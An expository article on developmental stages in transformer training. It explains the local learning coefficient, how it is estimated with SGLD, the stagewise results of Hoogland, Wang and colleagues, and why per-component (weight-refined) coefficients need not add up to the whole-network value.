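# Do transformers develop in whole-network stages or component by component?

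## What a developmental stage is and how one is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Its weights start out random, and an optimiser adjusts them over many thousands of training steps until the network predicts text well. It gains different abilities at different times. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a small language model of about 3 million weights through training. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases, and then how to reuse a pattern from earlier in the same text. Researchers call periods like these developmental stages.

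It is less clear whether such a stage belongs to the whole network or only to some of its parts. Hoogland and colleagues dated five stages, labelled LM1 to LM5, from a single number computed on all the weights together. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then measured the parts of the same kind of model one at a time, and found that two parts with the same function formed several thousand steps apart. The two findings need not conflict. A curve for the whole network could blur together many local changes, or most parts could change together at certain moments. To find when a large model acquired an ability, we need to know which is closer to the truth, because searching one curve takes much less work than searching thousands.

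### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Most layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. At each position in the text, an attention head distributes its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

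A component is any named part of the weights, whether an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. A circuit is a set of components that carry out one computation together. Components can form circuits because they share the residual stream, so a head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote. A head that needs another head's output cannot work until that output exists, so components cannot develop completely independently.

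Most of the evidence concerns a few types of head:

- A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. At "York" in "New York", it attends to "New".
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. If a story has already used the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" the head raises the probability of "ley".
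- A multigram head mainly stores common token sequences, with or without gaps. After "neither", it raises the probability of a "nor" some words later.

Wang and colleagues sorted the 16 heads of their two-layer model in this way and counted eleven multigram heads, two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one current-token head, which attends to the token at its own position. To find out what a head contributed, they ablated it by replacing its output with its average value, then looked at the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. The labels describe heads at the end of training. At step 8,500 of 50,000, some of the heads that finished as previous-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams.

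### Stages and boundaries

The standard record of training is the loss. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at chosen steps. Researchers who want to measure anything else afterwards have to use those copies.

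A developmental stage is a stretch of training during which a measured property of the model changes in one consistent way, such as rising throughout. A boundary between stages is the step at which one such change gives way to the next. Hoogland and colleagues place boundaries at plateaus, where a smoothed curve briefly stops rising or falling. The boundaries of a whole-network stage come from a quantity that describes the entire model, such as its loss, while those of a component-local stage come from a quantity that describes one part, such as a head or a layer. The same training run may therefore have different stages depending on which quantity is measured.

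In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves abruptly. During the flat period, the model often built an interpretable partial solution, while its outputs became repetitive and its internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel. Tracking those vectors would therefore reveal a good deal of development during what looks like one uneventful stage on the loss curve.

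A stage can also pass too quickly to show up in the loss. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) follows a transformer that learns synthetic sentences generated from a hierarchy of hidden variables. The setting is simple enough that a formula gives the loss level of each of five stages. At four checkpoints on the plateaus of stages two to five, the loss on the last token was 0.990, 0.392, 0.202 and 0.156 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The calculated levels were 0.945, 0.387, 0.201 and 0.156. But the network crossed the first stage within a few hundred steps, and the loss shows no plateau there.

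Those four checkpoints come from steps 2,048, 23,552, 93,184 and 1,048,576, and this kind of spacing is common. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), a study of transformers that learn an artificial grammar, represents its four stages by checkpoints at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152. Each step number after the first is eight or sixteen times the one before, so the four points are nearly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the first three fall within the first eighth of the range. The early checkpoints also give a reason to look at parts of the network separately, because only the first few layers contributed to the model's predictions when it was still using only the statistics of three neighbouring tokens.

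Stage boundaries can move depending on whether training time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The slope of a curve against log t is t times its slope against t, so a peak or trough falls at the same step on both axes, but a slowdown without a peak or trough does not. For example, a quantity that grows by the same amount every time the number of steps doubles has a constant slope on the logarithmic axis, and so no boundary, but it seems to level off on a linear axis. Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the quantities they track change less and less as training goes on. They acknowledge that their boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing, how flat a curve must be to count as a plateau, and the intervals between checkpoints.

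Researchers often cannot choose the last of these. For the open Pythia language models, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) could use checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000 and 3,000, and every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000. Other releases cover the early period less well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens of training text, and Apertus-8B has one for roughly every 210 billion. Of the 17 OLMo-3 checkpoints that the study selected, 11 fall no later than the first one for Apertus. If a head in Apertus formed within those first 210 billion tokens, the released checkpoints cannot show when it formed, or in what order relative to its neighbours.

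### The local learning coefficient

Two models with the same loss can differ in how far their weights can move without raising it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's learning coefficient to the neighbourhood of a single set of weights and introduced a way to estimate it in large networks.

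The definition concerns volume. Take weights w₀ at which the loss L has a local minimum, and a small neighbourhood around them. Choose a threshold ε and collect all the points in the neighbourhood whose loss is less than ε above L(w₀). Call the volume of this region V(ε). As the threshold falls towards zero the region shrinks, and in the simplest case it does so according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In general there is also a factor that is a power of −log ε; it drops out in the examples below.) With a large λ the low-loss region vanishes quickly. With a small λ much more of it survives, so there are many nearby settings that do almost as well. Such a minimum is degenerate.

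We can calculate the exponent by hand for simple losses. If L = w₁² + w₂², the points with L < ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the LLC is 1.

Now let the second weight enter to the fourth power, so that L = w₁² + w₂⁴. The first weight can differ from zero by at most ε^(1/2), but the second can differ by up to ε^(1/4), which is much larger when ε is small. At ε = 0.0001, the limits are 0.01 and 0.1. The area is proportional to the product of the two limits, ε^(3/4), so the LLC is 3/4.

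Finally, adding a third weight, w₃, that doesn't affect the loss w₁² + w₂² leaves the LLC at 1. The low-loss region becomes a cylinder whose base is the disc of area πε and whose height is the size of the neighbourhood, so its volume is still proportional to ε. If the loss were w₁² + w₂² + w₃² instead, the region would be a ball with volume proportional to ε^(3/2), and the LLC would be 3/2.

As Hoogland and colleagues point out, a quadratic weight adds 1/2 to the LLC, a quartic weight adds 1/4 and an unused weight adds nothing, so the LLC behaves like half of an effective parameter count. The contributions do not always add up, however. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of only 1/4, rather than 3/4, because it is zero along both axes and so has a large low-loss area. Steepness does not affect the LLC. The low-loss disc for 100w₁² + 100w₂² has a hundredth of the area of the disc for w₁² + w₂², but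 its area is still proportional to ε, so the LLC is still 1. Unlike the LLC, flatness measures that rely on second derivatives at the minimum cannot distinguish a quartic weight from an unused one.

λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is half as far above the minimum, because halving the threshold leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume. That fraction is one half in the first example and about 59 per cent in the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats the LLC as a measure of a model's effective complexity near a given set of weights.

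### Estimating it from a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises. Their method draws many weight settings w near the checkpoint w₀, each with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² )

Here n is the number of training samples and L is the loss on them. The first term favours settings with low loss, more strongly the larger β is. The second is a tether of strength γ that holds the samples close to the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

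λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) − L(w₀) )

A single weight shows why this recovers the exponent. If the loss is w² and there is no tether, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average rise in loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4, and for an unused weight the result is zero. These match the contributions found from the volumes. With the tether, a quadratic weight contributes somewhat less than 1/2, and the shortfall grows with γ, so estimates are comparable only when the settings match.

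In practice the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training on small batches, except that every step also adds random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They reused the same noise and batches every time, which makes the resulting curve smoother. The whole series took around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues run the same procedure but vary only one component's weights, which gives the weight-refined LLC.

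The accuracy of the estimates is known only in special cases. Lau and colleagues tested theirs on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched the exact values given by theory. Theory gives no exact value for a transformer trained on text. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats the estimator as valid for ranking points by degeneracy but finds the correct value harder to obtain, partly because a badly chosen step size can let the sampler fall into a different region with lower loss. For attention heads, Wang and colleagues likewise trust the order of two estimates more than their values.

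Using the LLC to measure stages means estimating it at checkpoints from the middle of training, but the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and these checkpoints are generally not at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analyzes the case where the loss is a plain slope. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's, and the formula returns −(nβ)²h²‖g‖², where g is the slope and h is the length of the tether. A true LLC is never negative and does not depend on a tether. Cai therefore treats the estimate at such a checkpoint as a response at one chosen scale, which is a weaker measurement than an LLC. Hoogland and colleagues still apply the estimator throughout training. They report stable values as long as the tether is strong enough, and list the reason for this as an open problem.

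Cai's own experiments on five small image classifiers suggest that turning points can also depend on the estimator. Cai used a variant based on how much the loss varies between samples, and corrected it for the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In all five runs, the corrected measure fell to a low point in mid-training and then rose. Batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected measure at epoch 40, and that measure kept falling until epoch 100 in every run, so a researcher looking for boundaries in it would have missed the low point.

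## Finding stages from a single curve for the whole network

The preprint *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that yields the stages LM1 to LM5. Its 2025 revision is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Both versions apply the method to two small transformers, one trained on ordinary text and one on a synthetic regression task.

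### From a curve to boundaries

The language model trained for 50,000 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, but used only every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis. They estimated the LLC of all the weights together, fitted a smooth curve to the noisy estimates with a Gaussian process, and computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number. A stage boundary is a checkpoint where that slope is zero.

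At a peak or a trough the slope passes through zero, so the boundary is easy to find. Where the curve flattens briefly before rising again, the smoothed slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so in these cases the researchers count any slope below a set tolerance as flat. They also require the slope at a boundary to be smaller than at the neighbouring checkpoints, since otherwise a run of adjacent checkpoints would qualify. Once someone has chosen these settings, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

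The language model has both kinds of boundary. Its LLC rises before and after steps 900 and 17,000, so those boundaries are pauses, and they depend on the tolerance and on using a logarithmic axis. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, which don't depend on the tolerance or the axis.

How to read the curve also depends on nβ, the factor in the estimator that controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. In theory, nβ should be n/log n, or about 324,000 for five million training sequences. A value that large requires very small sampling steps, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. The sampler can then reach weights with much higher loss than it would at the theoretical value. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so a change of 1 in the LLC corresponds to a change of about 0.05 nats in that average.

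The LLC estimates took about 200 hours on an A100, compared with about 6 hours to train the model. The researchers later cut the estimation time to about 2 hours on a TPU (Google's AI processor) by running fewer chains. Each estimate takes between 100 and 10,000 sampling steps, each of which takes about as much compute as a training step. The researchers don't expect the number of steps to grow with model size. If they are right, the method could be practical for much larger networks.

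### The free-energy argument

The reason for expecting boundaries in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe's theory gives the total probability of a region of settings after n samples as roughly exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

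F ≈ n · L(w\*) + λ(w\*) · log n

Here w\* is the best point in the region, L(w\*) is its loss and λ(w\*) is its LLC. The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. The first term penalises poor predictions and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

Suppose region A has a loss of 2.01 and an LLC of 20, and region B has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 30. After 1,000 samples, B's advantage from its lower loss is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, but the penalty for its extra complexity is 10 × log 1,000, or about 69, so the learner favours A. After 100,000 samples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 115, so the learner favours B. The switch comes at about 9,100 samples, when the loss falls and the LLC rises. A learner with many regions to choose from would go through a series of such switches, and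 its LLC would stay level in between.

This argument does not apply directly to the training of a real network. An optimiser moves a single set of weights in small steps and does not compare the free energies of different regions, so it is not guaranteed to switch regions when their free energies cross. The argument is also about the number of samples, which training steps replace here. Finally, the measured curves differ from the idealised ones because the LLC changes through most of training and is level only briefly at the stage boundaries.

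Stages in which the LLC falls are even harder to explain. During LM3, both the loss and the LLC fell. In the formula, a region with lower loss and lower LLC has lower free energy at every n, so an ideal Bayesian learner would never have preferred the earlier region. Hoogland and colleagues list a theory of these stages as an open problem. They justify the method by whether the stage boundaries coincide with changes in the model.

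### Five stages in a small language model

The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The table's last column gives the development the researchers matched to each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Matched to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
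| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

The model's predictions were closest to the actual frequencies of token pairs in the training text at the end of LM1. At that point, its loss was only 0.3 nats higher than that of the best possible predictor that uses a single token.

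The next change began at about the same step. The model has a learned vector for each position in the text, and setting all of these vectors to zero barely affected its loss until step 900, after which it increased the loss. To measure how much the model gained from knowing token order, the researchers collected 1,000 common sequences of each length, such as the tokens that make up "Linux" or "Python", and compared the loss on the last token with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The advantage on sequences of three and four tokens grew sharply during LM2.

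For LM3 and LM4 the evidence comes from the attention heads. The researchers fed the model random tokens, so that it could not rely on ordinary word statistics, and recorded where each head attended. Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. Two in the second layer increasingly showed the attention pattern of induction heads, which attend from a repeated token to the one that followed its earlier copy. During LM4 the model also improved at in-context learning, which is using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. This was measured by the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, which dropped.

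These matches are less tidy than they look in the table. Attention to the previous token began to rise in some first-layer heads during LM2 and kept rising through LM3 and LM4. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also started working together during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues say only that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. Their evidence is about timing, and they leave open for future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure or the reverse.

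### How much of LM3 is real

LM3 is the weakest of the stages with a match. The LLC had risen 48.9 by step 6,500, then fell 1.57 over the next 2,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the gain. This means the average rise in loss when the weights are randomly disturbed shrank by about 0.07 nats. The researchers reuse the same noise and batches at every checkpoint, so much of the random error is shared between checkpoints and a difference this small could be genuine. But the stage would disappear if a slightly different estimator turned the dip into a pause.

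Other estimates do move the fall. When Wang and colleagues measured the same model with nβ raised to 30 and a tether twice as strong, the fall came at steps 5,500 to 8,000 on some kinds of text, while on others the curve flattened out. They suspect that the settings did more than the text to cause the difference. They also found no fall in some runs with other random seeds, whereas Hoogland and colleagues report stages LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs.

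Two other measures of the whole network partly support these stages. The first is the path of the model's outputs during training. In the preprint, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the outputs on a fixed set of inputs, reduced them to three main directions of variation, and looked for points where the path turned sharply or circled a fixed centre. They found two such points, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4. The second measure is total curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss in every direction. Wang and colleagues found changes in it at the ends of LM1 and LM3 but could not separate LM2 from LM3. Total curvature also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had almost stopped rising.

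Each of the four boundaries has some support from a second measure, but neither of these measures shows all four. The evidence for a change in the model around steps 6,500 to 8,500 seems reasonable to me, while the evidence for a separate stage of falling complexity depends on a small dip.

The link between boundaries and behaviour is looser in a one-layer version of the model. At step 900, the same step as in the two-layer model, the one-layer model matched token-pair frequencies most closely and began to use position and learn common sequences. But step 900 is the second boundary in its LLC curve, because the LLC had already turned and fallen between steps 400 and 900. The two models therefore went through different numbers of stages before the same change in behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the earlier boundary.

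### Five stages in a regression model

The second transformer has about 52,000 weights. Each training sequence contains eight input-output pairs from a new random linear function, with some noise, and the model has to predict each output from the pairs before it. The task therefore consists entirely of in-context learning. The model's loss is the squared error, and the figures come from one of five runs with very similar curves.

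| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Matched to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting zero, whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse results on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with many weights shrinking to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

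Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, because the random functions average to zero. LR1 therefore resembles LM1, in which the language model learned the best prediction from the current token alone.

The falls in the LLC are much larger here than in the language model. Over LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier gain, while the loss hardly changed. Hoogland and colleagues partly explain this by noting that many weights in the final layer normalisation, a module that rescales each entry of a vector, went to zero in these stages. Once an entry's scaling weight and bias are both zero, the next layer's weights on that entry can take any value without affecting the output. Those weights then add nothing to the LLC, so it should fall. The argument strictly requires the normalisation weights to reach zero, and the researchers do not claim that it explains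 the whole decrease.

This model also changed in ways that the LLC curve does not mark. At around step 20,000, halfway through LR2, the curvature of the loss stopped rising and began to fall. At around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence, though it continued to improve on the earlier ones. The LLC kept rising through both changes. Based on how the model handled extreme inputs, the researchers suggest that LR2 and LR3 may contain further substages. Curvature is not a good substitute for the LLC, since it picked up only one of the four LLC boundaries.

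### The same network on other kinds of text

A whole-network LLC depends on the text used to compute the loss. The data-refined LLC (drLLC) keeps all the weights free to vary but replaces the training mix with a chosen kind of text. If the stages were a product of the training mix, changing the text should move their boundaries.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the two-layer language model with simple children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, several human languages written in the Latin alphabet, and computer code. Except for code, the curves looked like the original shifted up or down. Among the sciences, mathematics abstracts had the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics. In all four, the curve fell further during LM3 than the original did and kept falling into LM4.

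On code, the curve had a different shape and the development of induction stood out more. Code often repeats names and syntax, so copying earlier patterns improves predictions more there. The researchers brought out other stages by replacing the text with a simpler model's predictions. Comparing the network with a model that has no attention layers, and so can predict only from the current token, made the token-pair stage more prominent. Comparing it with a one-layer model did the same for the stage in which the network learned longer sequences.

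All the curves come from the same checkpoints of the same run, so their agreement across corpora cannot show that another training run would have the same stages. It does show that the main boundaries do not depend on the exact mix of text. The exception of code matters because an average over the training mix could hide a change that mainly affects one kind of text.

### What one curve leaves out

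The missing entry for LM5 is a large gap because this stage covers two thirds of the training run. The loss fell by 0.34 nats during it, almost twice as much as in LM3, yet the LLC barely moved and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in structure or behaviour. They note that LM5 might divide into further stages, but the estimates late in training are too noisy to tell.

The earlier stages were also incomplete. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same training run by measuring, for each of the 16 heads, how strongly disturbances to that head's weights were linked to the loss on a particular token in context. They used the resulting 16 numbers per token to plot each token as a point on a two-dimensional map. On the final map, tokens made of spaces and line breaks form a separate group, which the researchers link to counting such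 tokens. Some of these tokens had already separated during LM2 and LM3. Researchers had not noticed this development in the earlier study, although its stages cover the same period, because a plateau in the LLC shows only when to look, and they still had to guess what to look for.

Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to be visible between plateaus. Even these may be harder to see in larger models. The language model uses only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the GPT-2 vocabulary they come from, and the researchers think this may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each pair of tokens is rarer, and the model might not learn the common pairs in one burst. The researchers present their two models as case studies and do not claim that other architectures, data or training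 settings would produce the same stages.

The method works even though the network as a whole is not at a minimum when it reaches a boundary. The preprint's working hypothesis for why is that some parts of the model have reached a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero, for some parts of the data. A boundary in the whole-network curve would then reflect what is happening in those parts. Testing this requires separate estimates for individual parts of the network.

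## Measuring one head or layer at a time

The LLC of a whole network depends on how far all its weights can move without raising the loss. To get a value for one component, Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) changed only which weights the definition allows to move.

### Freezing the rest of the network

Split the weights of a checkpoint into two groups, w₀ = (r₀, c₀), where c₀ holds the weights of the chosen component and r₀ holds all the others. Keep r₀ fixed and look at other settings c of the component, close to c₀. Let V(ε) be the volume of those settings whose loss L(r₀, c) is less than ε above L(r₀, c₀). The weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) is the exponent λ with which this volume shrinks, or in the form that Wang and colleagues use,

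λ = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]  as ε → 0

As with the whole-network LLC, this counts the extra bits needed each time the permitted rise in loss halves.

The loss is still that of the entire network on ordinary text, but fewer weights are allowed to vary. In the two-layer language model, the residual stream has 256 entries and each layer has eight heads. If the heads share those entries equally, as is usual, each head has about 33,000 weights, or one per cent of the model. The definition also applies to any other set of weights, such as a whole layer or two heads whose weights vary together.

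### The estimator and its settings

The sampler is the one that Lau and colleagues introduced for whole networks. Wang and colleagues project each of its steps onto the component, which means that they set the step to zero for every other weight. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, a benchmark of such samplers, give the general form of a step. For one component it becomes

c_next = c − (s/2) · [ nβ · g + γ (c − c₀) ] + √s · noise

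Here, s is the step size, g is the slope of the loss on a small batch of text with respect to the component's weights, and γ is the strength of the tether, also called the localisation strength. The noise is a fresh random number with variance 1 for each weight. The estimate is again nβ times the average rise in loss.

Wang and colleagues use a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200. They run four chains of 200 draws for each estimate and keep every draw, including the early ones that researchers often discard as "burn-in".

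These settings determine how far the sampler moves from the trained weights. If a weight hardly affects the loss, each step pulls it a tenth of the way back to its trained value and adds noise of about 0.03. The two effects balance when the weight is typically about 0.07 from its trained value, and it gets close to that spread within ten steps. Keeping the early draws therefore lowers the estimate by only 2 or 3 per cent for such a weight.

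Other researchers have chosen very different settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also uses nβ = 30, but with a step size of 0.00005 and a tether of 0.01. It runs eight chains of 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each. That tether is too weak to matter over 4,000 steps. A weight that hardly affects the loss would drift about 0.4 from its trained value, roughly six times as far as under the settings of Wang and colleagues.

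The settings also determine which directions count. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for losses that rise as a parabola in every direction. A direction in which the second derivative of the loss is μ adds

½ · aμ / (1 + aμ),  with a = nβ/γ

to the estimate. In theory every such direction adds 1/2, however shallow the parabola. Under the settings of Wang and colleagues, a is 0.15, so a direction with μ = 100 adds 0.47, while one with μ = 1 adds only 0.07. An estimated wrLLC is therefore mostly a count of the directions in which the component is tightly constrained. If all directions are shallow, the estimate is simply a/2 times the total curvature.

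### Choosing the text as well as the weights

For the drLLC, the sampler varies all the weights but uses the gradient of the loss on the chosen text instead of the training mix. When Wang and colleagues compare the network with a simpler model, they replace the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's next-token probabilities are from the simpler model's, averaged over all positions.

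Both refinements can apply at once. The combined value measures how tightly one kind of text constrains one component, which allows predictions based on what a head does. Wang and colleagues found that, as predicted, heads that store phrases rare in computer code had lower values on code than on the training mix. Induction heads had higher values on code, also as predicted, since repetition is so common there.

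Changing the text can distort the estimate, however, because a minimum for the training mix is usually not a minimum for each kind of text in it. Suppose a model with a single weight w trains on equal amounts of two kinds of text, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where the loss on each kind still has a slope. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate on either kind alone is about −12, whereas without the slope it would be 0.12. The slopes in this example are unrealistically large for a single weight, but the same effect could lower a drLLC even at the end of training.

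Freezing weights has the opposite effect. If the whole network is at a minimum, so is every component, but a component can be at a minimum when the network is not. For example, if the loss is u² + (v − 1)² and both weights are zero, u is already at its best value and its wrLLC is well defined, even though v has not reached its best value of 1. This fits the preprint's hypothesis that parts of a network reach critical points before the whole does.

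### Component values need not add up

The wrLLCs of a network's components can add up to more or less than the network's LLC, as three losses with two weights each show below. We therefore can't simply use wrLLCs to say how much each head contributed to a rise in the whole-network curve. The calculations apply the definition of Wang and colleagues but do not come from their paper. They treat each weight as a component and place the checkpoint at u = v = 0.

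| Loss | u alone | v alone | Both together | Terms containing both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | none |
| (u − v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2uv |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | u²v² |

For u² + v², freezing v at zero leaves u², which has an LLC of 1/2. Freezing u at zero instead leaves v², also with an LLC of 1/2. The pair has the disc-shaped low-loss region from the first example of the LLC and an LLC of 1, so in this case the components' LLCs sum to the LLC of the pair.

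For (u − v)², freezing v at zero again leaves u², so each weight gets 1/2. But when both weights can move, equal changes to them don't affect the loss. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u = v, with a width proportional to √ε, and the value for the pair is only 1/2. Two heads that can compensate for each other would behave like this, since each seems constrained as long as the other stays fixed.

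If the loss is u²v², freezing v at zero makes the loss zero for every u, so u gets a value of 0. By symmetry, v does too. When both are free, the region where the loss is below ε is a cross along the two axes. Its area shrinks like √ε times a logarithm, so the pair gets a value of 1/2. The separate values sum to 0 even though the loss constrains the pair.

Published results agree with the values for the pairs. Ji and colleagues state that (u + v)², with two parameters, has an LLC of 1/2, and reversing the sign of v shows that (u − v)² has the same LLC. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved that when two parts of a loss share no weights, the LLC of their sum is the sum of their LLCs, and the LLC of their product is the smaller of the two. Since u² and v² each have an LLC of 1/2, u² + v² has an LLC of 1 and u²v² has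 an LLC of 1/2. The wrLLC of u in u²v² is 0 because freezing v at zero makes the loss zero for every u.

Neither rule covers (u − v)², where the weights are combined inside the square. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact value for any polynomial in two weights. It starts by plotting each term's exponents as a point. For u² + v², the points are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The diagonal crosses the line between them at (1, 1), and the value is 1 divided by that coordinate, which is 1. Expanding (u − v)² gives the same two points plus (1, 1), which lies on the same line, so the same calculation would also give 1. The algorithm avoids this error by checking for repeated factors and changing variables where necessary. With x = u − v, the loss is x², whose only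 point is (2, 0). The diagonal crosses the vertical line through that point at (2, 2), so the value is 1/2.

In a real network, the equivalent of the table's last column is the rise in loss when two components change together, minus the rises when each changes alone. Ji and colleagues call this difference the mixed terms. They include how changing one component affects the network's response to changes in the other. When the mixed terms are not zero, the component values may not be additive. This should be common in transformers, since later heads use the outputs of earlier heads.

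The estimates for separate parts can nearly add up to the estimate for the whole even when the true values don't. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimates for (u − v)² are 0.12 for each weight and 0.19 for the pair, so the sum of 0.23 is not far off. This happens because shallow directions contribute in proportion to their curvature, and the total curvature of a network is always the sum of the total curvatures of its parts. If the loss is a hundred times steeper, the estimates are 0.48 for each weight and 0.49 for the pair, so the sum is about twice the estimate for the pair. For u²v² the estimate for the pair is below 0.001, because the tether keeps both weights so close to zero that their product barely affects the loss. So if the estimates for all 16 heads added up to the estimate for the heads together, this would not show that the heads are independent.

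### A head's value depends on the other weights

A component's wrLLC is measured with the rest of the network frozen at its checkpoint values, so it depends on those values. Because training changes them too, a head's wrLLC can differ between checkpoints even if the head itself has not changed.

The loss u²v² also shows that one head's wrLLC can change when only another head has changed. Let v be how strongly an earlier head writes some information to the residual stream, and u how strongly a later head reads it. Suppose u stays at zero while v grows from zero. As soon as v is not zero, the loss as a function of u is a parabola, v²u², and the wrLLC of u jumps from 0 to 1/2. The estimated wrLLC rises more gradually, to 0.12 when v reaches 1 and 0.44 when v reaches 5. The whole-network LLC is 1/2 before and after. In the curves, the later head would appear to develop while the whole network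 appeared unchanged, although only the earlier head had changed.

The whole-network LLC can also fall while each component's wrLLC stays constant. One example is the loss u² + v² − 2kuv, where training some third part of the network raises k from 0 to 1. The wrLLC of each weight is 1/2 throughout, because the term with k disappears when the other weight is frozen at zero. The LLC of the pair is 1 until k reaches 1, where the loss becomes (u − v)² and the LLC drops to 1/2.

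A component-local stage is local only in the sense that the measurement varies just that component's weights. Its boundaries may have causes elsewhere in the model. One check is to measure how much the head's own weights changed between the two checkpoints. Another is to vary several components together, as Wang and colleagues did with the two induction heads.

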